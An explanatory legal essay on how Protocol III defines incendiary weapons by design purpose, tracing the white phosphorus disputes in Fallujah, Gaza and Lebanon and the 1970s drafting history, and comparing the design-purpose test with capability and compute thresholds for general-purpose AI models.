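# Defining a Restricted Technology by Its Design Purpose: The Incendiary Weapons Protocol and Dual-Use AI

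## What Protocol III covers, and the ways a rule can set its scope

Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts how armies may use incendiary weapons, such as napalm bombs and flamethrowers. Its drafters were reacting to the harm these weapons had done to civilians in Vietnam and other wars (Human Rights Watch, 2010). States adopted it in Geneva in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. It had 117 parties in August 2026 (Human Rights Watch and International Human Rights Clinic, *Uncontrolled Burn*, 2026).

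The protocol is of interest beyond the law of war because it defines the weapons it restricts by what they were designed to do. A munition counts as incendiary if its makers designed it primarily to burn. Armies use white phosphorus shells mainly to make smoke, and most lawyers and governments place them outside the protocol even though they can burn a person to the bone. A design-purpose test is a rule that covers a thing only if someone designed it mainly, specifically or solely for a named purpose. Legislators have written such tests for lasers and hacking software, and people drafting rules for artificial intelligence now face the same choice. A company may train a model for office work and programming and then find that it can also break into computer systems. Drafters must decide whether a rule on dangerous models should cover it, even though nobody built it for that purpose.

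### Article 1, phrase by phrase

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* defines an incendiary weapon as any weapon or munition designed primarily to start fires or burn people with flame or heat from a chemical reaction in a substance delivered to the target.

Protocol III sets its purpose test with the words "primarily designed." *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* (2016), a legal paper, interprets the phrase as referring to why engineers made the weapon, regardless of how soldiers later use it. On that reading, a smoke shell does not legally become an incendiary weapon when a gunner fires it at people to burn them, and a napalm bomb remains one even if a pilot drops it to mark a position. "Primarily" means that a munition may have several uses, but burning must be the main one. The definition would have covered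 fewer weapons if it had said "solely" and many more if it had said "partly."

The design purpose can be either "to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". A bomb designed to burn fuel depots is therefore an incendiary weapon even if its designers did not intend it to burn people.

The remaining phrases concern how the weapon burns. The burn has to come from flame or heat, which excludes agents such as mustard gas that blister skin by their chemical action on the body. The heat has to come from a chemical reaction, and the reacting substance has to reach the target. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008), which recommended US ratification, explains that a laser stays outside the protocol even if its primary effect is to burn people, because it delivers no burning substance. So a harmful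 purpose is not enough to bring a weapon under the protocol.

White phosphorus is the opposite case. It ignites on contact with oxygen and burns at about 815°C. One American artillery round, the 155mm M825E1, scatters burning wedges of it over a radius of about 125 metres, according to Human Rights Watch. The round meets every part of the definition that concerns mechanism, so only its design purpose could exclude it. This makes it a clean test of what a design-purpose rule leaves out.

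Article 1 also lists forms that incendiary weapons can take: flamethrowers, fougasses (dug-in charges that throw burning fuel), shells, rockets, grenades, mines and bombs. The list does little to determine whether a particular weapon is incendiary, because a shell of the same shape can be an incendiary weapon or a smoke munition.

### Incidental fire and additional fire

Two exemptions follow the definition. People often run them together, although they rest on different ideas.

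One of Protocol III's exclusions covers munitions that "may have incidental incendiary effects", such as illuminants, tracers (bullets that burn visibly so that a gunner can follow their path), smoke and signalling systems. The fire is a side effect of producing light or smoke.

The other exemption is for munitions that combine blast, penetration or fragmentation with an "additional" incendiary effect. Engineers add this effect deliberately, so that a projectile that pierces a fuel tank also lights the fuel. Unlike the incidental exemption, this one applies only if the incendiary effect was designed for use against military objectives, such as armoured vehicles, aircraft and installations, and not specifically to burn people. *Incendiary weapons*, a glossary entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds anti-tank missiles as an example.

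In Article 1, "incidental" describes how the fire relates to the munition's purpose, not how large the fire is. A shell's burning effect can be large, certain and well known to everyone who handles it, and still be incidental to making smoke. Human Rights Watch objects that white phosphorus can have substantial incendiary effects that still pass as incidental.

Some munitions do not fit neatly into either exemption. *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* gives the example of a mortar round that its makers describe as a smoke round, but that soldiers also value because fire and smoke together drive enemies out of cover. The fire is not the round's declared main function, but it is hardly accidental. The exemption for additional effects does not obviously help, since smoke is not among the effects it lists. The round's classification then depends on the word "primarily",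 and the paper finds little in the protocol to guide that decision.

The words "white phosphorus" and "napalm" do not appear in the text. The ICRC entry gives both as examples of incendiary substances, but the US Defense Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that white phosphorus "does not fit, and was not intended to fall within, the definition". The department was classifying a chemical, whereas Article 1 classifies munitions. A grenade filled with white phosphorus and designed primarily to set buildings alight would meet the definition, as the 2016 paper also concludes. The department's blanket answer therefore goes further than the wording supports, though it may accurately reflect what the negotiators wanted.

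### Four munitions sorted

Applied to four common munitions, Article 1 gives these results.

| Munition | Main design purpose | Place of fire in the design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm bomb | Burning objects and people | The purpose itself | Incendiary weapon |
| White phosphorus smoke shell | Hiding troops or vehicles | By-product of the smoke | Outside, as incidental |
| Armour-piercing incendiary round | Penetrating vehicles and aircraft | Deliberate extra, for use against equipment | Outside, as additional |
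| Flare | Light or a signal | By-product of the light | Outside, as incidental |

Everyone agrees that Protocol III covers napalm bombs. Lawfare's *The Jus in Bello of White Phosphorus*, an article on the law of conduct in war that strongly defends the current definition, uses napalm as its model of a weapon the protocol governs.

The three exempt munitions fall outside the definition because burning is not their main purpose. The amount of burning does not affect this, so the smoke shell is exempt along with the flare, although a shell that spreads burning wedges across a neighbourhood is far more dangerous to the people living there. The armour-piercing round is also exempt, even though its fire is deliberate. Munitions with the same chemistry can be classified differently if their main purposes differ, and the hypothetical phosphorus grenade for setting buildings alight would sit in the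 top row.

Protocol III also excludes high-explosive bombs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that blast and fragmentation weapons may burn people or start fires as a secondary effect, meaning a harmful effect of something designed mainly for another purpose. Few people object to this exclusion, since a rule covering every munition able to start a fire would cover most of an army's stockpile.

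### What follows for a weapon inside the definition

Article 2 has four rules. States may never attack civilians or civilian objects with incendiary weapons. They may never use air-delivered incendiary weapons against a military target inside a concentration of civilians, such as an inhabited part of a city, a village, a refugee column or a group of nomads. They may attack such a target with ground-launched incendiary weapons only if it is clearly separated from the civilians and the attackers take all feasible precautions to confine the fire and limit the harm. They may not attack forests or other plant cover with incendiary weapons unless the plants hide combatants or military objectives, or are military objectives themselves.

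The stricter rule for aircraft has a historical reason. The White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), which sent the protocol to the US Senate, cites the very heavy civilian casualties that air-delivered incendiaries caused in towns and villages in past conflicts. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic object that the burns are the same whether a plane or a howitzer delivers the substance.

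All four rules concern use. A state that has joined the protocol may still make, store and sell napalm. It may also drop napalm on enemy soldiers in open country, since, as Lawfare points out, the limits protect civilians and not combatants. *Uncontrolled Burn* calls for a much stronger rule, banning the production, transfer, stockpiling and use of incendiary weapons, including white phosphorus munitions. By contrast, when the United States joined in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiaries inside civilian areas where it judges that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. In the 1997 package, the State Department gave the example of a store of biological agents that explosives might scatter but fire would destroy. Seventeen states had objected to the reservation by late 2010, according to Human Rights Watch.

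Bringing white phosphorus shells under the definition might matter less than the heated argument over it suggests. *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* argues that only the rule on air-delivered weapons adds anything to the customary law that already binds every state, and that rule would not cover the many disputed shells fired by artillery. Human Rights Watch proposed tightening the restrictions as well as the definition. A drafter can set a rule's scope separately from its requirements, pairing a wide scope with light duties or a narrow one with a total ban.

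### Five ways to set the scope of a rule

Design purpose is one of several criteria a rule can use to set its scope. It is attractive because it settles an item's status early. An officer can know before a battle which shells in store are incendiary weapons, and a manufacturer can know before production starts whether its product will be one. The drawback is that this criterion ignores secondary effects.

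A rule can rely instead on the supplier's declared purpose, also called the intended purpose, which is the use the supplier states in a product's instructions, advertising and documentation. This is easy to check, but the supplier decides what to declare. Human Rights Watch thinks the most natural reading of "primarily designed" is the purpose that the developer and manufacturer identify. On that reading, Protocol III already comes close to a declared-purpose rule. The 2016 paper resists that reading, arguing that if a manufacturer labels a round for smoke but sells it for its incendiary effect, the round's real function should count.

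A rule can also set its scope by the user's purpose, so the same object's status can change with the person holding it. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely works this way. Peter Kaiser, a spokesman for the organisation that implements it, explained that white phosphorus is legitimate for making smoke but prohibited when someone specifically intends to use its toxic or caustic properties as a weapon. A user-purpose rule covers misuse that a design-purpose test misses, but it requires evidence of the user's intent. Human Rights Watch warns that an outside observer often cannot tell why a soldier fired a phosphorus shell, so an army could burn a target and say it wanted a smokescreen.

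Critics of Protocol III prefer to define weapons by effect or capability. Human Rights Watch proposed an effects-based definition, which covers something because of the harm it causes, whatever its makers designed it for. It would include any munition that tends to have the substantial effect of burning people and starting fires, and a state that wanted an exception would have to show that the fire was minimal. The convention already uses an effects test in its Protocol I, also from 1980, which bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. But "primary" still limits the test to a weapon's main effect, and someone judging a phosphorus shell might well conclude that its main effect is smoke. The word "substantial" in the Human Rights Watch proposal therefore changes the rule at least as much as the move from design to effect.

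The corresponding idea in AI policy is the hazardous capability, a model's ability to do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws. A rule can set a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which duties or safeguards begin to apply. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get a model to do, such as refusals, filters and access checks. Testers can measure a capability, unlike an effect, before the model has harmed anyone.

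Finally, a rule can use a measurable proxy, something harmless in itself that tends to accompany the danger and is easy to verify. The main example for AI is the compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Developers can estimate that number before training begins. Protocol III's rule on aircraft is a rough equivalent. It treats air delivery as a proxy for danger to civilians, and witnesses can usually tell whether a plane dropped the bomb. The objection to that rule applies to proxies in general, because some of the things they leave out are as dangerous as the things they cover.

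Real rules mix these criteria. Article 1 joins design purpose to a mechanism, and Article 2 adds place and means of delivery.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to sort by purpose

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and was not built for one application. The language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. Such a model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and program code through the model and gradually adjust the numbers to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions they can check.

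Developers choose the data, the amount of computation and the behaviour to reward, but they do not specify each skill a model learns. Predicting program code accurately depends on regularities in how programs run and where they fail, so training on code tends to produce some ability to find faults in it, whether or not anyone intended it.

This is why developers may discover an ability only after training. They can forecast fairly well how a model's general performance will improve with more data and computation, but they are much less able to predict which particular tasks it will manage. They therefore test the finished model, and testers find only what they think to try. A better-worded request, a connection to other software or further training may later bring out an ability that the first tests missed.

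A general-purpose AI model is like a white phosphorus shell in that both are dual-use, and their legitimate and harmful uses are hard to separate. The same reaction makes the shell's smoke and causes the burning, and finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. But an engineer who fills a shell with white phosphorus knows that it will burn, while the developers of a general-purpose model may not yet know what it can do. The true answer to "Primarily designed for what?" is then "many tasks", which is nearly useless for deciding whether a rule on one hazard should apply.

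### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can be put to a munition, a hacking tool or a model.

1. Who decides the purpose? Protocol III is silent on this. Human Rights Watch reads the text as pointing to the maker, and the 2016 paper argues that the decision cannot rest with the maker alone.

2. On what evidence? A label is the simplest kind. The *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* paper suggests a more searching test: would armies have distributed the weapon as widely if it did not burn? If probably not, that is evidence that burning should count as equivalent to a primary function. The test gets behind the label, at the cost of guessing about purchases that nobody made.

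3. What becomes of the secondary effect? Under Protocol III it drops out altogether if it is incidental, and also if it is an additional effect meant for equipment. A different rule could count it in full, or attach a lighter duty to it.

4. What happens when use departs from design? Under Protocol III the munition's status stays as it was. The general law of war still forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and Lawfare relies on this when it urges investigators to concentrate on the attack and not on the munition. That answer is only as good as the general law behind it. Where there is none, a product that passes the purpose test can be misused without breaking any rule.

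## White phosphorus in Fallujah, Gaza and Lebanon

American troops fired white phosphorus at insurgents in the Iraqi city of Fallujah in 2004. Israeli forces burst it over Gaza in 2008–09 and over southern Lebanon from 2023. Protocol III did not bind the United States in 2004 and has never bound Israel, so none of these episodes tests the treaty directly. Lawyers on both sides have still argued about them in the treaty's terms. They mainly disagree about whether a smoke shell becomes an incendiary weapon when someone fires it to burn people.

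### How a phosphorus shell works

Investigators identified the M825, an American 155mm artillery shell, in both Gaza and Lebanon. It holds 116 felt wedges soaked in about 5.8 kilograms of white phosphorus. When gunners set it to burst above the ground, small charges scatter the wedges and the phosphorus ignites in the air. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026), the burning wedges fall over an area 125 to 250 metres across, depending on the height and angle of the burst. Their dense white smoke lasts about seven minutes and, unlike the smoke from ordinary smoke shells, interferes with infrared sights and tracking systems.

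A wedge burns until its phosphorus is used up or it is cut off from air. Any phosphorus left can reignite later, and people in Gaza were still injuring themselves by stepping on remnants 12 days after the fighting. Phosphorus can also reignite inside wounds. Stian Nordengen Christensen's *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* summarises a case from *The Lancet* in which doctors in Gaza saw white smoke rising from an 18-year-old's burns a day after he reached the burns unit. While they were removing the phosphorus particles, some came loose and burned a nurse on the neck. The body also absorbs phosphorus through burns, and the resulting damage to the liver, kidneys and heart can kill someone with burns on less than a tenth of their skin.

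Armies use phosphorus munitions to hide troops behind smoke, light up ground at night, mark targets, send signals, set fire to fuel and ammunition, and drive enemy fighters out of cover so that other weapons can kill them. Fire is an unwanted hazard when the aim is a smokescreen, the purpose when the target is a fuel dump, and part of the purpose when troops are clearing a trench.

The danger depends a good deal on the height of the burst. The best height for lighting a battlefield is about 500 metres. Few burning fragments should reach anyone below from that height, though Ibbotson and Shang (2025), in *Is White phosphorus an inhumane weapon?*, warn that some may still be alight when they land. A ground burst produces a denser smoke screen than an airburst and keeps the burning wedges closer together, according to *Rain of Fire*, Human Rights Watch's investigation of the 2008–09 Gaza war.

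### Fallujah, 2004

The best evidence of what American gunners did in Fallujah is a review of the battle by three soldiers who took part, published in the journal *Field Artillery* in the spring of 2005. Duke University's *White phosphorus sometimes can be lawfully employed as an anti-personnel weapon* (2016) reproduces the key passage. The soldiers called white phosphorus "an effective and versatile munition". They used it for smokescreens at two breaches in the city's defences, and later against insurgents in trenches and foxholes whom high explosive could not reach. In these "shake and bake" missions, the phosphorus drove the insurgents into the open and high explosive killed them.

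The review drew little controversy until November 2005, when a documentary on Italian public television renewed charges about phosphorus in Fallujah. The Pentagon then confirmed that its forces had used phosphorus munitions there but denied using them against civilians (Callan and Henry, *Baptized by Fire*, 2015). A Defense Department spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Barry Venable, reportedly told the BBC that the troops had used phosphorus as "an incendiary weapon against enemy combatants". Human Rights Watch later presented this remark to the treaty's member states. Venable also said that the fire, the smoke and sometimes the terror of the explosion would force fighters out of their holes.

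General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the munition's two main functions were producing smoke and marking targets. He argued that phosphorus weapons are incendiary in the ordinary sense but not as Protocol III defines the word. Under a design-purpose test, the Pentagon could admit that gunners had fired the shells for their incendiary effect and still deny that the shells were incendiary weapons under the protocol.

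The United States did not join the protocol until 2009, so it was a hypothetical question whether the 2004 attacks in Fallujah would have violated it. Legal scholars still debated the question. Christensen reports that Roman Reyhani thought the rule on ground-launched weapons would have prohibited the attacks because gunners fired into the city without knowing whom they would hit. Gary Solis, who wrote a textbook on the law of armed conflict, replied that the protocol does not prohibit armies from burning combatants. That does not answer Reyhani's complaint, which was about poor precautions for civilians.

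### Gaza, 2008–09

Israel's offensive in Gaza, Operation Cast Lead, lasted 22 days from 27 December 2008. On 7 January a military spokesman told CNN that white phosphorus was "absolutely not being used". Two days later, researchers from Human Rights Watch (2009) on a ridge overlooking Gaza watched several phosphorus shells burst over what appeared to be Gaza City and Jabaliya.

Human Rights Watch researchers entered Gaza three days after the fighting ended and found 24 spent phosphorus shells in civilian areas. In the six cases they documented, the shells, the burning wedges or the resulting fires killed 12 civilians, including seven children. Nobody knows the total, because Gaza's hospitals lacked the tools to tell phosphorus burns from other burns. Missiles, bombs and ordinary shells killed many more people than phosphorus did.

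On 15 January at least three phosphorus shells hit the main compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, where about 700 civilians were sheltering. UN officials had spent the morning telling Israeli officers that the shells were landing closer and asking them to stop. The attack wounded three people, gutted four buildings and destroyed medical supplies worth more than $3.7 million. Two days later the army fired at least three shells that burst over a UN school in Beit Lahiya housing about 1,600 displaced people. A discharged shell fell into a classroom and killed two brothers as they slept.

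Israel's explanation changed as evidence emerged. After the first denials, officials said that the army was using all its weapons lawfully. A military inquiry then acknowledged two kinds of phosphorus munition, according to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem (2009). The less common kind contained phosphorus as a major component and was not meant to produce smoke. The inquiry defended its use by saying that troops had fired it at open areas. The foreign ministry said that the army had used phosphorus for marking, signalling and screening, and had fired no exploding phosphorus munitions in built-up areas. It added, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Israel* (2023), that any "incidental incendiary effects" did not make the munitions incendiary weapons. The quoted phrase comes from the protocol, which Israel had never joined.

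Human Rights Watch doubted the smokescreen explanation because there were no Israeli troops on the ground near the UNRWA compound or the school to hide at the time, and the army had ordinary 155mm smoke shells that do not start fires. It concluded that the pattern "strongly suggests" the army wanted the fire. This is an inference from circumstances, and elsewhere in the same investigation the organisation wrote only that the army "may have" fired phosphorus for its incendiary effect. Callan and Henry overstate the conclusion as a finding that the use "must have been solely" incendiary. Without the fire orders, outsiders can do little more than strongly suspect that the army intended the fire.

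In March 2011 the human rights group Yesh Gvul petitioned Israel's High Court over the army's use of white phosphorus. The state replied in November that the laws of war allow phosphorus smokescreens in urban areas, but that the deputy chief of staff had ordered a large reduction in the use of the shells, according to Ynet's *State to court*. In May 2013 the state said the army would stop firing phosphorus shells in built-up areas, with two narrow exceptions it would not disclose. Its lawyer, Yuval Roitman, called this a matter of policy, "not a commitment in a legal sense", according to the Palestinian news service JMCC, citing *Haaretz*.

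The judges heard the exceptions without the petitioners present. On 9 July 2013 they dismissed the petition (Human Rights Watch, *Israel*, 2013). Justice Edna Arbel wrote that the conditions would make phosphorus "an extreme exception in highly particular circumstances". The judges also ordered the army to fully review phosphorus and its alternatives, and told the state to notify the petitioners' lawyer if the orders changed (Arbel, Melcer and Danziger, *Hess v. Chief of General Staff*, 2013). The petitioners therefore won a restriction on the shells without a ruling that they were incendiary weapons. But because the exceptions are secret, nobody outside the court and the army can tell whether a later airburst over a town broke the policy.

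### Lebanon, 2023–26

Reports of white phosphorus use in southern Lebanon began in October 2023, within days of the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. Amnesty International called for a war crimes investigation of an attack on the border village of Dhayra that injured at least nine civilians, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *Israel's Use of White Phosphorus and the Inadequacy of International Law*. Israel at first denied using phosphorus in the conflict with Hamas.

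The largest count comes from an online archive of videos and photographs run by Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at the Delft University of Technology. The archive lists 286 bursts of individual munitions from 189 incidents between October 2023 and May 2026. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic cite the figure but say that Human Rights Watch has not independently verified the 2023–24 strikes it includes. In its own research, Human Rights Watch documented widespread use across border villages between October 2023 and May 2024.

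The figures for 2026 are smaller and better verified. Baydoun verified images of 22 incidents between March and May, involving 33 munitions, and traced 17 of the incidents to the towns of Al Khiam, Arnoun, Yohmor and Zawtar. Human Rights Watch then independently verified and located "these incidents", along with one from 2025. The wording leaves it unclear whether this second check covered all 22 incidents or only the 17.

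On 3 March 2026, at least two white phosphorus shells burst over a residential part of Yohmor, one of these towns. Human Rights Watch identified them from the distinctive shape of the smoke cloud and located photographs of burning roofs and a burning car within a circle less than 160 metres in radius. The Israeli military had issued an order at 5:27 that morning for residents to leave, and Human Rights Watch could not confirm whether anyone was still there or whether the phosphorus injured anyone. The photographs were enough to establish where the shells burst and what probably caught fire, but not why the gunners fired.

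Human Rights Watch also pointed to an alternative, the M150 smoke shell, which an Israeli company makes and the army has used before to hide its forces. It says that such shells can have the same effect with far less harm to civilians. An army that has both shells can therefore make smoke without the burns that phosphorus causes. Article 1 exempts a phosphorus smoke shell even when a safer one is available.

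Israel is not a party to Protocol III, although Lebanon is, so the definition did not bind Israel in Lebanon or Gaza. If Israel had joined and the shells had counted as incendiary, the protocol's weaker rule would have applied, because the army fired them from the ground.

### Whether firing a shell to burn people changes what it is

Several American military lawyers hold that a weapon's classification depends on its design, however it is later used. Matthew Aiesi, writing for Lawfare, and Kevin Coble and John Tramazzo, writing for the Lieber Institute, argue that phosphorus munitions are designed for smoke, light and marking, so their burning is incidental and Protocol III does not apply. The US Defense Department writes in its *Law of War Manual* that using a non-incendiary weapon to burn people is "technically not subject to the additional restrictions", and that phosphorus "may be used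 as an antipersonnel weapon" if the general rules of war allow it. Christensen also interprets "designed" to exclude how a weapon is actually used.

Others think the gunner's purpose matters. Reeves (2010), in *The "incendiary" effect of white phosphorous in counterinsurgency operations*, argues that the protocol's application "hinges on whether the munitions' incendiary capabilities are the primary reason for use". Peter Herby, who headed the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross during the Gaza war, said something similar in the ICRC's *Phosphorous weapons* (2009). In his view, Protocol III's limits cover phosphorus used "as an incendiary weapon", meaning to set fire to military targets, while phosphorus used for smoke or marking is covered only by the general rules. Reeves is a US Army officer, so opinion within the American military was divided.

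Callan and Henry retell an example from Reeves in which a commander is fighting in a city where civilians and enemy fighters are mixed together. On Reeves's reading, if the commander fires phosphorus to hide his unit, and the general rules allow the attack, some civilian casualties may be lawful, but if he fires the same shells to burn enemy positions, he breaks Protocol III. On the fixed reading, the protocol covers neither attack. Callan and Henry call Reeves's distinction arbitrary because the civilians' burns are the same in both cases, and they add that a battlefield commander's intent is hard to discern. They blame the protocol's wording for these problems, not Reeves.

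The fixed reading fits the text better. Article 1 defines weapons by design, and Article 2 regulates attacks, so the drafters evidently knew how to write rules about conduct and kept conduct out of the definition. Reeves does not explain in the summary of his argument, nor Herby in his interview, how "designed" could mean "used". Their reading does fit the protocol's aim of protecting civilians, and it avoids the odd result that an army may deliberately burn a target with a smoke shell where it could not use napalm. But these are stronger reasons to amend the definition than to read it as if it had already been amended.

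The fixed reading resolves less than its defenders suppose, because they take the design purpose as given, and the British Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon describe that purpose differently. The ministry's 2004 manual, which Christensen quotes, describes white phosphorus as "designed to set fire to targets such as fuel and ammunition dumps" or to make smoke. Setting fire to objects is one of the two purposes that Article 1 names. If a particular round has both functions, someone still has to decide which is primary, and a general statement that phosphorus is for smoke does not settle that.

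How armies use a munition can be evidence of its purpose. British and American soldiers used phosphorus munitions throughout the Second World War, British special forces cleared positions with phosphorus grenades in the Falklands, and American gunners did much the same with shells in Fallujah. If an army keeps buying a munition partly because it drives people out of trenches, that is some evidence of what the munition is for. Such evidence is relevant under Christensen's test, which depends on whether armies would have distributed a weapon as widely without its incendiary effect, but a single shot can't change a shell's status. The M825, sold as a smoke projectile, probably still counts as a smoke munition, but a grenade that infantry carry mainly to clear bunkers might not.

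### Phosphorus under the Chemical Weapons Convention

White phosphorus is poisonous and also burns, so people often call it a chemical weapon. Crimes of War (2005) reported that during the Fallujah controversy some commentators argued it becomes one when troops fire it directly at enemy fighters. Classifying it as a chemical weapon would have greater consequences than applying Protocol III, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons altogether, including their production and storage.

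The convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm "through its chemical action on life processes". Aiesi, Coble and Tramazzo argue that phosphorus harms people by heat, and that it does not appear on the convention's lists of chemicals. The second argument is weak because, as Christensen points out, the lists are not exhaustive and serve only to identify chemicals for verification. He also cites medical evidence that absorbed phosphorus causes organ failure, and concludes that it is plainly a toxic chemical.

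A toxic chemical is not automatically a chemical weapon, though, because the Chemical Weapons Convention permits military uses that do not depend on toxicity. Its implementing body therefore accepts phosphorus smoke, and marking, lighting and setting fire to objects are also lawful under the convention. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic want phosphorus munitions banned, but they also accept that the convention does not cover them, because armies use them for their ability to burn.

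The main dispute is over using white phosphorus to drive fighters out of cover. Solis and the legal scholars Ian MacLeod and Anthony Rogers thought the tactic in Fallujah relied on fire, not poison. Reyhani and Joseph Tessier thought it relied on toxic smoke. Christensen sides with them, but his argument is weak. He concedes that the smoke probably did not need to be toxic for the tactic to work, but still concludes that the tactic relied on toxicity because he counts the insurgents' inability to hold their positions as "temporary incapacitation".

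Christensen's other argument is stronger. The convention also forbids the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Phosphorus smoke briefly irritates the eyes and lungs, much as tear gas does, and gunners in Fallujah used it to expose people to lethal fire. He concludes that the convention prohibits the tactic on this ground too, but leaves open whether that made the attacks in Fallujah unlawful.

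Defenders of the Fallujah tactic have to argue under the chemical treaty that the phosphorus worked by burning, and under Protocol III that burning is incidental to the shell's purpose. These arguments are compatible because the chemical treaty classifies a weapon by the property its user relies on, while Protocol III classifies it by the purpose it was designed for.

### What the general law of war adds

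The standard reply to concerns about exempt munitions is that the general law of war still covers them. Coble and Tramazzo set this out for the Lieber Institute. Distinction requires troops to aim at military targets and never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires feasible steps to reduce that harm, such as warning civilians, choosing a different munition or changing the height of the burst. These rules bind every state, including those that have not joined Protocol III, and apply to any shell, whatever its intended purpose.

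This reply is serious, and in Gaza it gave critics a better argument than the definition did. The duty of precaution applies whatever the gunner's purpose. Human Rights Watch argued that the army had a safer shell for making smoke over a crowded neighbourhood, and that scattering burning wedges there to start fires would be indiscriminate. It concluded that the airbursts were unlawful even if the army meant them only as a screen.

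One objection is that ordinary smoke does not block infrared tracking. Human Rights Watch answered that the army fired phosphorus by day, when it had no need to block night vision, and that there was no evidence of Hamas firing guided anti-tank missiles. The first argument is weak because infrared trackers also work in daylight. The second is stronger, but the legal test is what commanders had reason to expect, and investigators rarely see the intelligence they had.

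The general rules all have that problem, because they require someone to weigh expected harm against expected advantage, using information that the attacking army usually keeps to itself. Protocol III's rule on air-delivered incendiaries requires no weighing. An attack is unlawful if the target is inside a concentration of civilians. The rule for ground-launched incendiaries also includes a firmer requirement than a balance, since the target must be clearly separate from the civilians. Christensen regards that rule as redundant, because custom already requires armies to distinguish civilians from military targets. Coble and Tramazzo say that neither rule reflects customary law, even though they defend the exemption. They seem to be right, because general law can permit an attack on a target that stands among civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. The exemption therefore removes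 some protection for civilians, even against artillery.

Combatants get less protection from either body of law. Protocol III does not protect them, and the general rule against unnecessary suffering is vague. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law states a more specific rule, that troops may use incendiary weapons against people only if no less harmful weapon could feasibly put them out of action. Christensen thinks this covers phosphorus, because the rule does not contain the word "primarily". Aiesi rejects the rule in his Lawfare article, arguing that the study relied on too few states and that phosphorus is not an incendiary weapon anyway. He compared national military manuals and found that six countries, including the United States, France and Germany, have no special rule against firing phosphorus at enemy troops, while Britain, Norway and New Zealand limit it. This split among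 allies makes it hard to argue that there is a settled custom.

Charles Dunlap, in his Duke University post, thinks the flexibility is worth keeping. He accepts that firing phosphorus at people would usually be unwise or even illegal, but argues that nobody can foresee every situation in war, and that in some of them a repugnant weapon might result in the fewest deaths. Armies often set themselves stricter limits than the law does. In 2016 a spokesman for the US-led coalition against the Islamic State said that it fired phosphorus rounds only in areas free of civilians and never at enemy forces. As Dunlap notes, in the American view no law required the coalition to avoid firing phosphorus at enemy forces, and an army can change limits it has set by policy.

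## Design or effect: the dispute over the definition, 1974 to 2026

The governments that tried hardest to outlaw incendiary weapons in the 1970s also wanted to exempt smoke munitions. Like their opponents, they defined incendiary weapons by what the weapons were mainly designed to do. Delegates argued instead about napalm, soldiers in the open, and shells that both explode and burn. The campaign to define these weapons by their effects began only in 2010, after the Gaza war.

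### What the experts heard about burns

In 1972, amid growing concern over napalm, the UN General Assembly described incendiary weapons as "a category of arms viewed with horror". The International Committee of the Red Cross then held meetings of government experts in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 to consider which conventional weapons states might ban or restrict.

The experts at Lucerne agreed that severe burns were probably the most painful kind of wound and often stayed painful for a long time. According to the conference report, quoted by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic, some burns specialists testified that napalm and white phosphorus burns were generally deeper than others and carried "a greater risk of mortality and permanent disability". Other participants worried that phosphorus could go on burning inside a wound. Some states also objected to leaving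 phosphorus munitions out of any agreement because of the burns they cause, so ignorance of the harm does not explain the exemption that followed.

In the mid-1970s, the main alternative to a design test was a definition by ingredients. *The conference of government experts on the use of certain conventional weapons* (1976), an article by the rapporteur of the Lugano meeting, compares Dutch and Swedish proposals on "flame munitions", the category that included napalm. The Netherlands, with Australia and Denmark, defined these munitions as "based on a gelled hydrocarbon" (thickened fuel). The Netherlands wanted to stop aircraft from dropping them on military targets in towns unless ground troops were fighting there or about to do so. Sweden wanted to ban them everywhere, including on the battlefield, and defined them as munitions "primarily designed" to burn people or set fire to objects with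 flame.

The rapporteur described the Swedish wording as a definition by effects, but Human Rights Watch now objects to almost the same wording because it ignores effects. Compared with a list of ingredients, a clause about what a weapon was designed to do must have seemed to be about harm.

### Five drafts with the same test

The United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Conference* (1979) reproduces the rival proposals that governments made in Geneva in 1978 and 1979, before the main negotiations. All used the phrase "primarily designed", but they differed over how armies could use the weapons and which munitions to exempt.

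| Sponsors | Main rule | Smoke munitions | Munitions that combine blast, fragments or penetration with fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen states, including Austria, Egypt, Mexico and Sweden | No use at all | Exempt | Exempt if designed specifically for use against aircraft, armour and similar targets |
| Mexico alone | No use at all | Exempt | No exemption |
| Australia and the Netherlands (revised draft) | No attacks on civilians, and no air attacks with napalm on targets among them | Exempt | Exempt if fire is not the principal effect |
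| Denmark and Norway | No attacks on civilians, with limits on air attacks and on burning soldiers | Exempt | Exempt if fire is not the principal effect |
| Indonesia | No use, except against certain military targets | Not named | Exempt if used only against aircraft and armoured vehicles |

Even Mexico, which took the strictest position, exempted "illuminants, tracers, smoke or signalling systems". Jamaica and Mexico asked the other sponsors of the thirteen-state draft to remove its exemption for combined-effects munitions, so that the prohibition would be "total", but they did not ask them to extend it to smoke shells.

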